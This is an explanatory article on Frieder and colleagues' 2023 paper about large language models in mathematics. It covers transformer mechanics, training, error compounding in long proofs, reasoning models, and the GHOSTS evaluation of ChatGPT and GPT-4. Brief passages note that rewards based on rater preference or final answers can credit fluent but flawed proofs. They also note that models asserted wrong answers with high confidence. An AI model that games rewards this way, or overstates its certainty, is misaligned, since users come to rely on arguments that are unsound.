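# "Large Language Models for Mathematicians" by Frieder, Berner, Petersen and Lukasiewicz (2023)

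## What is the paper, and how does it explain a language model?

*Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) is a twenty-page expository paper by Simon Frieder, Julius Berner, Philipp Petersen and Thomas Lukasiewicz. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next; people then use it to answer questions and to write. The best known in 2023 were ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, and the stronger GPT-4. The authors examine how such models can assist mathematicians. They conclude that a model is useful for tasks such as looking up a definition or suggesting an approach, but that it doesn't prove things reliably, so a mathematician has to check what it writes. They also thought the models could change how mathematicians work.

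All four authors work where mathematics and machine learning overlap. Frieder wrote in *DPhil the Future*, a series by Oxford doctoral students about their research, that he was in the last year of a doctorate in computer science and held earlier degrees in both pure mathematics and computer science. Berner received his doctorate from the University of Vienna in 2023 and then took a research post at the California Institute of Technology, according to *Julius Berner*, a profile by his later employer, NVIDIA. His thesis was on the mathematical analysis of deep learning, according to its abstract in the University of Vienna's *Einladung zur öffentlichen Defensio*. Petersen was an assistant professor at the University of Vienna, and his staff page there lists a course on the mathematics of machine learning for the summer of 2023. Lukasiewicz received a professorship at Oxford in 2010 and became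 professor of artificial intelligence techniques at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) in April 2022, according to TU Wien's notice of his appointment.

They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 7 December 2023. It came out the same month in *Internationale Mathematische Nachrichten* (International Mathematical News), the journal of the Austrian Mathematical Society, number 254, pages 1 to 20. According to MacTutor's *The Austrian Mathematical Society*, the journal usually contains reports on developments in mathematics, book reviews, historical essays and obituaries. It suits the paper, which Frieder described as a write-up for mathematicians, whereas the same group's earlier and much longer test of ChatGPT was written for machine learning researchers.

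*Large Language Models for Mathematicians* was revised on 2 April 2024. The revision kept the same advice but added a line distinguishing the paper from a survey by the mathematician Geordie Williamson, who had asked what deep learning in general can do for pure mathematicians. His subject includes networks that a mathematician trains on data from a particular problem, such as a large table of knots or graphs. Frieder and colleagues cover only ready-made models that work in ordinary language.

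### How a transformer produces the next token

Before giving advice, the authors describe the transformer, the 2017 neural network design used by all the models in their paper. They describe it mathematically, and a mathematician can read the description as the definition of one very large function. Its input is a finite sequence of tokens, and its output is a probability distribution over the next token. A chatbot produces an answer of any length by evaluating this function repeatedly.

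A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. Developers fix the vocabulary, a finite list of possible tokens, before training starts. The usual algorithm begins with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words therefore end up as one token, while rarer words are split into several. Frieder and colleagues give the example of "discontinuity", which splits into "dis", "contin" and "uity". Because the algorithm merges by frequency alone, the pieces need not match the parts a linguist or mathematician would choose (here, "dis" and "continuity"). Developers sometimes add rules of their own. For LLaMA 2, a family of models that the American company Meta released in July 2023, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and split every number into its separate digits.

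After tokenization the text is a list of integers, each the index of a token in the vocabulary. The next step, embedding, turns each integer into a vector. The model holds a matrix with one row for every token, and the integer selects a row. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 whose code the authors follow, a row has 768 entries. These entries are parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual entries.

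An embedding depends only on which token it stands for, so the vector for "pi" is the same at the start of a sentence and at the end. Positional encoding adds information about where each token appears. GPT-2 has a second matrix with one row for each position in the text, and it adds the first row to the first token's vector, the second row to the second token's vector, and so on. This is necessary because the next step takes averages, which do not depend on the order of their terms. Without positional encoding, one round of averaging would give the full stop the same vector in "A implies B." as in "B implies A."

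That averaging step is self-attention. From the vector of each token, the model computes three new vectors by multiplying it with three matrices of parameters. Their names are the query, the key and the value. The model compares the query of one token with the keys of the others to determine how much weight each of them gets, and then averages their values with those weights. In matrix form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

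For a text of n tokens, Q, K and V are matrices with n rows, and row i holds the query, key or value of the i-th token. Kᵀ is the transpose of K, so QKᵀ is an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the query of token i with the key of token j. The number of entries in each query or key vector is d. Softmax replaces every entry s of the table by exp(s) and divides it by the sum of these exponentials over its row, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying by V then forms the weighted averages of the values. In a model that generates text from left to right, the weight of every later token is zero, so the average for token i covers only tokens 1 to i.

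This example uses the formula to compute the new vector for "pi", the last token in the text "Prove that pi", with each word treated as one token and d = 4. The numbers are invented; in a real model, training determines them.

| Token | Key | Inner product with the query (1, 1, 1, 1) | Divided by √4 = 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
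| that | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| pi | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. Suppose the value vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0) for "Prove", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "that" and (0, 0, 1, 0) for "pi". Their weighted average is (0.67, 0.09, 0.24, 0). Two thirds of the new vector at "pi" comes from "Prove", and later steps can use the fact that this pi appears in a request for a proof.

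The same example shows why the inner products are divided by √d. Without the division, the exponentials would be those of 4, 0 and 2, and "Prove" would get 87 per cent of the weight. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product has variance d. When d is large, one token would therefore often get nearly all the weight, and the gradients used in training would be very small. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

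A real model runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel and joins their results. Each head has its own three matrices and can weight the text differently.

Attention is the only step in a transformer that combines information from different tokens; the other steps process each token's vector separately. In "Let f be continuous on [0, 1]. Then f is bounded," the vector for the second "f" initially contains no information about continuity. The hypothesis can affect what the model writes after "Then f is" only if an attention step carries that information over from the first sentence.

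The feed-forward layer comes next. It multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, applies a fixed non-linear function to every coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The parameters are the same for every token. GPT-2 also adds the output of each step to its input, so that the step modifies the vector instead of replacing it. It rescales the vectors between steps to keep their size steady. One attention step and one feed-forward layer make a block. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks in a row and the largest has 48, each with its own parameters.

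The last component, the prediction head, multiplies the final vector of the last token by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In the sampling step, the program around the model picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities. In the paper's example, GPT-2 continues "Prove that pi" with "is". The program appends "is" to the text and runs the model again on "Prove that pi is", and so on until the model produces a token that marks the end. This procedure is called autoregressive because each new token depends on the tokens before it, including those the model has just written. The same question can get different answers because of the random draws. No step tests whether a sentence is true, which is part of why the authors expected trouble with proofs.

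### Training, and a comparison with GPT-4

Developers set the parameters by training the model to predict the next token in existing text. The model computes a probability distribution for the next token, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm, the loss is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one hundredth. The developers then move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this with more text. People do not have to label anything, because the text already contains the correct next token. Since the average for each token covers only the tokens before it, a single pass over a passage of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand predictions to train on.

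"Large Language Models for Mathematicians" uses LLaMA 2 to illustrate the scale of training. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens in 1.7 million GPU hours. A single GPU, the kind of chip that does these calculations, would have needed about 196 years. Touvron and colleagues processed 4 million tokens at a time, so the parameters were adjusted roughly half a million times, and they noted that the loss was still falling when they stopped. No mathematics department could repeat such a run, so a mathematician who wants to use a language model has to take one that a company has already trained.

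Frieder called the paper's technical part a formal write-up of LLaMA 2, but the authors write that they follow the GPT-2 code. The two designs differ in some details. LLaMA 2 uses a different non-linear function in its feed-forward layers and a simpler rescaling between steps. It encodes position by rotating the queries and keys instead of adding something to the embeddings. The rotation angles depend on each token's position, so the inner product of a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter version, several heads share keys and values, so the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The attention formula and the order of the steps are the same in both designs, so a reader who understands the paper's explanation of GPT-2 also understands LLaMA 2, except for these details.

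A remark in the paper about how good these models were holds up less well. The authors wrote that the LLaMA models rivalled GPT-4. Meta's own figures for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 contradict this (percentages of correct answers):

| Test | LLaMA 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
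| HumanEval (short programs) | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

Touvron and colleagues wrote of "a large gap" between LLaMA 2 and GPT-4. The claim that LLaMA 2 was comparable would have been fair about GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model, on the first two tests, though not on programming. LLaMA 2 was also weaker at mathematics than the table suggests. Touvron and colleagues give its average over GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, as 35.2 per cent, which means it scored only about 14 per cent on MATH. They reported that the chat version seemed to be on a par with some closed models when people rated its answers for helpfulness and safety, but such ratings are weak evidence about mathematics. A mathematician who accepted the claim and chose the free model would have had noticeably worse help than GPT-4 gave.

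### What the account leaves out

ChatGPT required more than training in next-token prediction. A model trained only to predict the next token continues whatever text it is given, and a likely continuation of "Prove that pi is irrational." is another exercise, because exercise sheets list one exercise after another. Frieder and colleagues name InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that showed how to make such a model follow instructions, but they do not explain its method, which is training on human feedback.

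Touvron and colleagues described a version of this training for LLaMA 2. First they trained the model further on sample prompts with good answers, still by next-token prediction. Then they had people choose the better of two answers, and used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally they adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. One technique was to sample several answers to a prompt, keep the highest-scoring one, and train on it. Another was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, receives a score as its reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more probable. The omission matters for the paper's readers because the score reflects what raters liked, so a fluent proof with a gap that the raters did not notice can score as highly as a correct one.

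The paper does not cover reasoning models because they did not exist yet. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write long intermediate work, which it can check and revise, before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the paper's revision.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model. The company first ran an experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which it trained an ordinary pretrained model further using only reinforcement learning. Nobody wrote out examples of good reasoning for the model to imitate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which added DeepSeek's work in later versions, the model was rewarded for accuracy and for keeping to a format that separates the thinking from the answer. A program can test accuracy by comparing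 the final answer with the known one or by running the code that the model wrote. The training algorithm samples a group of responses to the same problem and makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

The resulting model reasoned well, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational thinking, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in one language. It then trained on the best responses from that stage, along with other kinds of material, about 800,000 samples in all. A final round of reinforcement learning also used human preferences.

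The same blocks still compute the next token, and the program still samples it in the way Frieder and colleagues describe, but the model writes more before it answers. A transformer has a fixed number of blocks, so it performs a limited amount of computation for each token, and an immediate answer can draw on no more than that. If the model first writes two thousand tokens of working, it performs the computation two thousand times, and attention lets each new token use the earlier lines, including any that point out a mistake. The gain in mathematics was large. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as the Irish Examiner reported in *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* (2026). However, DeepSeek's accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number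 through a faulty argument gets the same reward as one with a sound argument.

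## Why did the authors expect models to fail at proofs, and were they right?

*Large Language Models for Mathematicians* opens with two answers from the ChatGPT version of 30 January 2023. One prompt asked for a function from the real numbers to the real numbers that is continuous at exactly one point. ChatGPT proposed

f(x) = x² for x ≠ 0, and f(0) = 1,

and wrote that f is continuous at 0 and nowhere else. The truth is the reverse. As x approaches 0, x² approaches 0 and not 1, so f jumps at 0. Near every other point f agrees with x², which is continuous. ChatGPT had given a function that is discontinuous at exactly one point.

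A correct answer is the function g with g(x) = x for rational x and g(x) = 0 for irrational x. It is continuous at 0 because |g(x)| is never larger than |x|. At any other point a, g has no limit because its values are close to a at nearby rational numbers but 0 at nearby irrational numbers.

The other prompt was to prove that ∫|fg| dμ ≤ ‖g‖₁‖f‖∞. Here ‖g‖₁ is the integral of |g|, and ‖f‖∞ is the smallest number that |f| exceeds only on a set of measure zero. ChatGPT wrote M for ‖f‖∞, took any ε > 0, and split the integral into two parts. The set where |f| > M + ε has measure zero, so the integral over it is zero. Everywhere else |fg| ≤ (M + ε)|g|. The whole integral is therefore at most (M + ε)‖g‖₁, and letting ε go to 0 gives the result.

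The authors call this proof correct and helpful, and most lecturers would probably give it full marks. It has a small gap, because the last step assumes that ‖g‖₁ is finite, which the prompt did not say. If ‖g‖₁ is infinite, the bound (M + ε)‖g‖₁ is infinite for every ε, so letting ε tend to 0 does not prove the inequality. The inequality still holds, because the right-hand side is infinite if M > 0, and if M = 0, then f is zero almost everywhere and the left-hand side is 0. ChatGPT could have avoided the problem by leaving out ε, since the set where |f| > M is the union of the measure-zero sets where |f| > M + 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and therefore has measure zero.

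Frieder and colleagues gave four reasons to expect errors when a model writes a whole proof: errors add up as the proof gets longer, models do not revise, they answer a different question from the one posed, and they are weak at arithmetic.

### Errors add up with length

One wrong statement usually invalidates a proof. The authors assumed that each token (a word or part of a word) a model predicts has some chance e of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a proof of n tokens has no errors is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. If e is 0.1 per cent, this chance is about 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.7 per cent for 5,000.

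The argument is older than the paper. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces its best-known version to the computer scientist Yann LeCun in 2022 and lists its three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Nobody disputes the algebra, so whether the argument holds depends on these assumptions.

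The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a model never recovers from an error. If a model notices and repairs 95 per cent of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 0.1 to 0.005 per cent per token, and the chance of a correct 5,000-token proof rises from 0.7 to about 78 per cent. Repeated attempts also help if correct proofs can be recognized. Even without repairs, with a perfect checker and 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0067)⁵⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent.

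The model needs far fewer tokens if the proof is checked in pieces. Suppose the proof consists of ten lemmas of 500 tokens each. An attempt at one lemma succeeds about 61 per cent of the time, so the model needs about 8,000 tokens on average to get all ten right. If it wrote the whole proof in one go and started again after every failure, it would need about 149 attempts, or roughly 740,000 tokens. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model, where accuracy decays exponentially over one long run but splitting the run into segments with resets suppresses the decay.

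Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of a constant error rate. They cite measurements in which only about 9 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and they argue that the serious errors happen at these key tokens. With k key tokens, their formula for the chance of a correct text is

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key is the error rate at key tokens and e_non the much lower rate at the others.

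Concentrating the errors on key tokens does not by itself make a long proof more likely to be correct. Our 5,000 tokens contain five errors on average. If all the errors fall on 450 key tokens, each key token has an error rate of 1.1 per cent, and the chance of a flawless text is still about 0.7 per cent. That chance falls more slowly with length only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The hypothesis seems doubtful for proofs, since a longer proof usually has more steps that can go wrong.

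Majumdar (2026) proves in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that the chance of an acceptable output falls at least exponentially with length. However, the proof assumes that later text never undoes an earlier error and that the error rate at every step stays above some fixed positive number, which is close to assuming what the critics deny. Majumdar also proves that a perfect verifier that corrects errors along the way slows the decline. The first result therefore applies to models that never repair their errors, and it does not establish how often real models do.

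Miranda proposes to settle the matter by measuring how success falls with length in systems that combine a model with a checker, and seeing whether (1 − e)ⁿ or a formula that allows recovery fits better. The post reports no results from this test.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured how accuracy falls with task length when a model works alone, without tools. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repetitive tasks with a single right answer, such as adding two long numbers or replacing every letter in a string with the next one. The exponential formula, which assumes that errors at different steps are independent, fitted badly in all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy was nearly perfect for short inputs, then collapsed faster than exponentially around a length that ranged from 7 to 344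 steps. The independence assumption is therefore wrong, but on long tasks this makes accuracy lower than the formula predicts.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found one cause of such declines. They gave models a table that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. Then they edited the conversation history to vary the number of wrong totals. Models made new mistakes more often when the history contained more wrong totals, even though a step counted as correct if it properly updated the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Larger models had the same problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely.

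Reasoning models did not have this problem in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues. Without written reasoning, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 failed to carry out even four steps in one turn. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, carried out over 100, and GPT-5 over 2,100. Sinha and colleagues also point out that, under the exponential formula, a small gain in accuracy per step can allow much longer work. Lowering the error rate per step from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises the length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

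Frieder and colleagues were right that long proofs are riskier than short ones. But their formula is a poor guide to how long a proof a model can write, because errors are not independent and can be corrected. The step counts from the experiments do not apply to proofs either, because the experiments used mechanical tasks and a proof also requires ideas.

### The evidence that steps do harm

The authors wrote that experiments had confirmed the exponential argument, and cited one. For that experiment, reported in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and tested models on 5,000 of them. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 6.9 per cent right when it gave only the answer and 5.3 per cent when it wrote out a solution first.

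This is weak evidence. The model failed on more than nine problems in ten whether it answered directly or wrote a full solution, and the gap amounts to about 80 problems. The comparison was not perfectly even, since the search for the best output kept 20 candidates for direct answers and 10 for full solutions. The experiment also didn't measure how accuracy changes with length. Hendrycks and colleagues only hypothesized that mistakes in a partial solution build up and cause errors in later steps. They added that writing out steps could raise accuracy once models became more reliable.

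That had already happened by the time Frieder and colleagues wrote. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models eight sample problems before each new one. In one version the samples had only answers, and in the other they had worked solutions, which led the model to write out its own steps. On the GSM8K word problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

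| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Writing out steps hurt the small models, as it had hurt GPT-2, but helped the large ones very much. GSM8K is easier than MATH, so the table alone does not overturn the older result. But *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 newer models and found gains of up to 41.6 per cent on MATH itself.

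Wei and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came only from producing more tokens. They had LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, write a row of dots before its answer instead of working through the steps. It scored 6.4 per cent, about the same as the 6.5 per cent it got by answering at once, compared with 14.3 per cent when it wrote out the steps. So the content of the steps matters, not just the extra computation.

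One of their findings does support the authors' basic worry. Of 50 wrong solutions from LaMDA, 46 per cent were almost correct and failed only because of a single slip in arithmetic, mix-up of symbols or missing step.

### Models did not revise

The authors say that mathematicians normally begin a proof with a rough sketch that omits the safe steps, then refine it over several rounds. The models of 2023 wrote from start to finish and typically did not return to earlier statements. A model cannot delete a token it has produced, so it can only revise by writing that an earlier line was wrong and continuing. Published proofs contain few such corrections, because people remove their mistakes before they publish.

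According to the review of earlier research in *AhaPro* (2026), models could not reliably correct their own work without outside feedback and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They did better when told where the error was, so part of the difficulty was in finding the mistake.

Reasoning models changed this considerably. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) associates models such as DeepSeek-R1 with checking intermediate results and going back to revise faulty steps. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes models do both more often, so an error in a reasoning model's draft need not end up in the proof. Repairs of this kind raised the figure from 0.7 to 78 per cent in the calculation above, although the 95 per cent repair rate was only an illustration.

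However, a model that writes "wait, let's re-evaluate" has not necessarily found an error. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines whether such moments are real self-correction. In one experiment, the researchers made models reconsider at points where they were uncertain, and accuracy rose, so the models had not already been reconsidering whenever they needed to. Frieder et al.'s claim was accurate for ChatGPT but is out of date for reasoning models, which do revise but still miss some of their mistakes.

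### Answering a different question

Frieder and colleagues attribute the failed continuity example to the training data. Functions discontinuous at only one point come up much more often than functions continuous at only one point, so the model answered the more common question. They warn that a model may also prove a theorem under stronger assumptions than the user stated, without mentioning it. For example, a model asked to show that every continuous function on [0, 1] has a maximum might set the derivative to zero, which assumes that the function is differentiable. The paper's example of a good proof has a minor version of this problem, because ChatGPT assumed without saying so that ‖g‖₁ was finite.

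The calculations with (1 − e)ⁿ do not cover this kind of failure, because every line of the proof can be correct. Repeated attempts may not help either. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish errors that vary between attempts from errors that recur in all of them, and a majority vote removes only the errors that vary. An error that comes from the training data is likely to recur. If the model misread the question the same way each time, the 500 attempts above would be far from independent, and a checker would catch the problem only if it compared the proof with the statement the user asked about.

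GPT-4 later answered the continuity question correctly, according to a footnote in the paper. This is weak evidence that the habit had gone, because the question is a standard exercise and the right answer may have appeared more often in GPT-4's training data. A better test would change one hypothesis in a familiar problem and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found a related tendency to favour what looks familiar in models that reason internally, without writing text. On multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one option and later switched to another in 32 per cent of cases. In 72 per cent of these switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The model switched to the correct answer in 52 per cent of the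 switches, so more reasoning often corrected a choice based on resemblance, but far from always. The experiment involved no proofs, so it supports Frieder et al.'s explanation only indirectly.

### Arithmetic

The authors' last reason was that models struggle to add and multiply, especially with large numbers, because they have no built-in numerical solver. Addition is awkward for a model that writes from left to right because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, 4,444,444 + 5,555,555 is 9,999,999, but 4,444,444 + 5,555,556 is 10,000,000. A model that answers immediately has to work out every carry before it writes anything. If it writes out the addition column by column from the right, each step is easy.

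The paper mentions two early remedies: Toolformer, which trains a model to call outside programs, and a plugin that connected GPT-4 to the calculation service WolframAlpha. Later evidence favours this approach. Sprague and colleagues found that writing out steps helps models mainly with calculation and symbol manipulation. They also found that models did better still when they only translated the problem into formal expressions and left the solving to a program.

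Training has also made models better at arithmetic without tools. GPT-5 did a long series of additions when it kept the running total for over 2,100 steps. But Hou and colleagues found that even in ordinary addition, the accuracy of strong models from 2025 collapsed once the numbers were long enough. A conventional program adds numbers of any practical length without error, so there is little reason to let a model do long sums by itself.

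A calculator fixes only some of a model's errors on problems that involve arithmetic. When Wei and colleagues used a program to recompute the equations in the largest PaLM's solutions, the model's score on GSM8K rose only from 56.9 to 58.6 per cent. They also read 45 wrong solutions by a smaller, 62-billion-parameter PaLM. In 20 of them the model had misunderstood the question, and in 18 it had left out a step.

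## Which uses did the paper recommend, and on what evidence?

*Large Language Models for Mathematicians* advises mathematicians to use a model for four smaller jobs, staying involved and checking the results, rather than rely on it for a complete proof.

A mathematician can use a language model like a search engine to explain a definition, find the established name of a vaguely described concept, or find references for a statement. Frieder et al. warn that models make up plausible content (hallucination), so the user has to verify the answer, including whether a reference exists. They also warn that a model may recommend over-hyped articles too often and leave out good work that few people have cited, which then becomes even harder to find. Verifying the answer can catch made-up content, but it doesn't show which papers are missing.

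To brainstorm, a mathematician asks a model for the general idea of a proof, without the details. The idea may not work. Because a model learns from a large body of existing arguments, the authors expected it to favour the most standard ideas. They thought newcomers to a field would benefit most, since experts usually know those ideas already.

A model can also look for mistakes in a proof, and a mathematician can often confirm a reported mistake immediately. Frieder et al. expected models to attend more to form than to meaning and to overlook complex errors, so a proof may still be wrong even if the model reports no mistakes.

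The last use is collaborative writing. The mathematician asks the model for a sketch or one part of a proof, points out errors, and has the model fix them and add detail. "Large Language Models for Mathematicians" warns that errors can still get in, and that people who work this way do not always know whether they have solved the problem.

Frieder and colleagues also expected developers to build models specifically for proving theorems, perhaps by combining them with proof assistants. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Writing such proofs by hand is very slow. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, mention that verifying Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took a group eleven years. Proof assistants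 also give little help in finding a proof. A language model could supply candidate proofs quickly, and the proof assistant would reject the faulty ones. Frieder and colleagues called the first attempts very promising.

### The GHOSTS test

Most of the evidence for this advice comes from an earlier study by eight researchers, including all four authors. Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, tested GPT-4 and two versions of ChatGPT, from 9 and 30 January 2023. They assembled 709 prompts in six parts, whose names supply the letters of GHOSTS:

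| Part | Task | Prompts for each ChatGPT version | Prompts for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | Exercises from textbooks on functional analysis, topology and probability | 130 | 50 |
| Holes-in-Proofs | Filling a gap in a given proof | 162 | 30 |
| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | Problems from a training book for competitions | 101 | 10 |
| Symbolic-Integration | Finding antiderivatives | 100 | 10 |
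| MATH | A sample from the competition problems of Hendrycks and colleagues | 138 | 40 |
| Search-Engine-Aspects | Stating definitions, naming a concept from its description, outlining proofs of named theorems | 78 | 30 |

The researchers tested GPT-4 on a subset called miniGHOSTS, which has ten prompts from each of the 17 files that make up the six parts. They entered every prompt in a new session and rated the first answer, without asking follow-up questions.

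Raters scored answers from 1 to 5. Their instructions illustrate the scale with a question asking for the prime divisors of 111, which are 3 and 37. A model that responds with facts about differential equations has not understood the question and gets a 1. The answer "8 and 6" is entirely wrong and gets a 2, and "3 and 6" is partly right and gets a 3. A mostly correct answer gets a 4, such as "3 and 37" for the prime divisors of 222, which leaves out 2. Only a completely correct answer gets a 5. Frieder and colleagues set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5, because 2 is the lowest rating for a model that has understood the question.

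The raters were some of the study's authors. Their qualifications ranged from a master's degree in mathematics to a professorship, and the more senior raters took the harder prompts. The two ChatGPT versions each answered the 709 prompts and 24 reworded ones, and GPT-4 answered 170, so there were 2 × 733 + 170 = 1,636 ratings.

One of the exercises, from Rudin's *Functional Analysis*, asks for a proof that if A and B are compact subsets of a topological vector space, then so is A + B, the set of all sums a + b. The 30 January version of ChatGPT replied that the statement is false in general and offered a counterexample in the plane:

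A = [−1, 1] × {0} and B = {0} × [−1, 1].

ChatGPT correctly worked out that A + B is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], but then wrongly asserted that this square is not compact. The square is compact because it is closed and bounded. In general, A + B is compact whenever A and B are, because addition is continuous and maps the compact set A × B onto A + B. The rater gave the answer a 2 and noted that ChatGPT had sounded highly confident. The models almost never expressed doubt, even when they were completely wrong.

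The two ChatGPT versions averaged 3.20 and 3.29, below the pass mark, and GPT-4 averaged 4.15. On the integrals, the 9 January version of ChatGPT averaged 2.51 and GPT-4 averaged 3.50. Some of ChatGPT's mistakes on the integrals were very simple, such as giving the antiderivative of x²/2 as x³/3 + C instead of x³/6 + C. The 9 January version answered 29 per cent of the MATH sample perfectly, and GPT-4, which was tested on fewer MATH problems, answered 70 per cent perfectly. GPT-4 fell below the pass mark on only two of the 17 files, chapter 2 of Rudin's book and the olympiad problems. The olympiad problems were also the hardest part for the 9 January version, which scored 2 on three quarters of them, 4 on one and 5 on none.

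Frieder and colleagues also tested whether better prompts help. They reworded about a fifth of the olympiad problems, either adding "Let's answer this question step by step" or making the task explicit with words such as "Prove that". The 9 January version then made fewer wrong statements and calculation errors but more logical errors. Its average rose only slightly, and the problems remained too hard for it.

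### How well GHOSTS supports the advice

The best-supported use is looking up concepts. ChatGPT did best at naming a concept from its description, with the 9 January version averaging 4.30. It also recited most definitions correctly, though it sometimes chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word. When asked about distributions, which are generalized functions in functional analysis, it tended to explain probability distributions instead. A student might miss this error, which an expert would notice at once.

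GHOSTS did not test how well the models find references, the other half of the search advice. None of the prompts asked for literature, so the study can't show how often the models invented a paper or whether they overlooked little-cited work.

"Large Language Models for Mathematicians" also did not test brainstorming. The closest prompts are 18 requests to outline the proofs of well-known theorems in functional analysis. These test whether a model can recall a published proof, whereas a mathematician who brainstorms needs ideas for a proof they don't already know.

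The tests also did not cover finding errors in proofs. In Holes-in-Proofs, the researchers deleted part of a correct proof and told the model that something was missing, so the model had to fill a gap but never had to find one. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* nevertheless credits models with "detecting and filling gaps" in its conclusion. The paper also attributes the good results on Holes-in-Proofs to the context that the user supplied. This is possible, but the problems may simply have been easier, since 102 of the 162 prompts came from school-level prealgebra and precalculus. Nobody checked by giving the models the same problems without the partial proofs.

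The paper also wrongly states that all three models received all 709 GHOSTS prompts, when GPT-4 received only the 170 in miniGHOSTS. A caption elsewhere mentions a "representative subset", but only for one diagram. This affects the comparison because olympiad problems and integrals, on which ChatGPT did very badly, make up 28 per cent of GHOSTS but only 12 per cent of miniGHOSTS. Given the ratings above, the 9 January version of ChatGPT can't have averaged more than about 2.3 on the olympiad problems. If these two parts had counted for only 12 per cent and its average on the rest had stayed the same, its overall average would have been about 3.4 instead of 3.20. The different weighting therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gap between its average and GPT-4's.

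Most of GPT-4's lead was therefore real. When Frieder and colleagues compared all three models on miniGHOSTS alone, GPT-4 had almost twice as many perfect ratings as either ChatGPT version and about half as many 1s and 2s. They chose the subset to match the 30 January version's average and spread on each file, and they say it is meant for comparing models with that version, not for judging a model in absolute terms. Results on single files are very uncertain. GPT-4's average rating of 3.50 on integrals comes from ten answers with a standard deviation of 1.43. Even if the ten answers were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2.5 to 4.5, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4 would pass on integrals in general.

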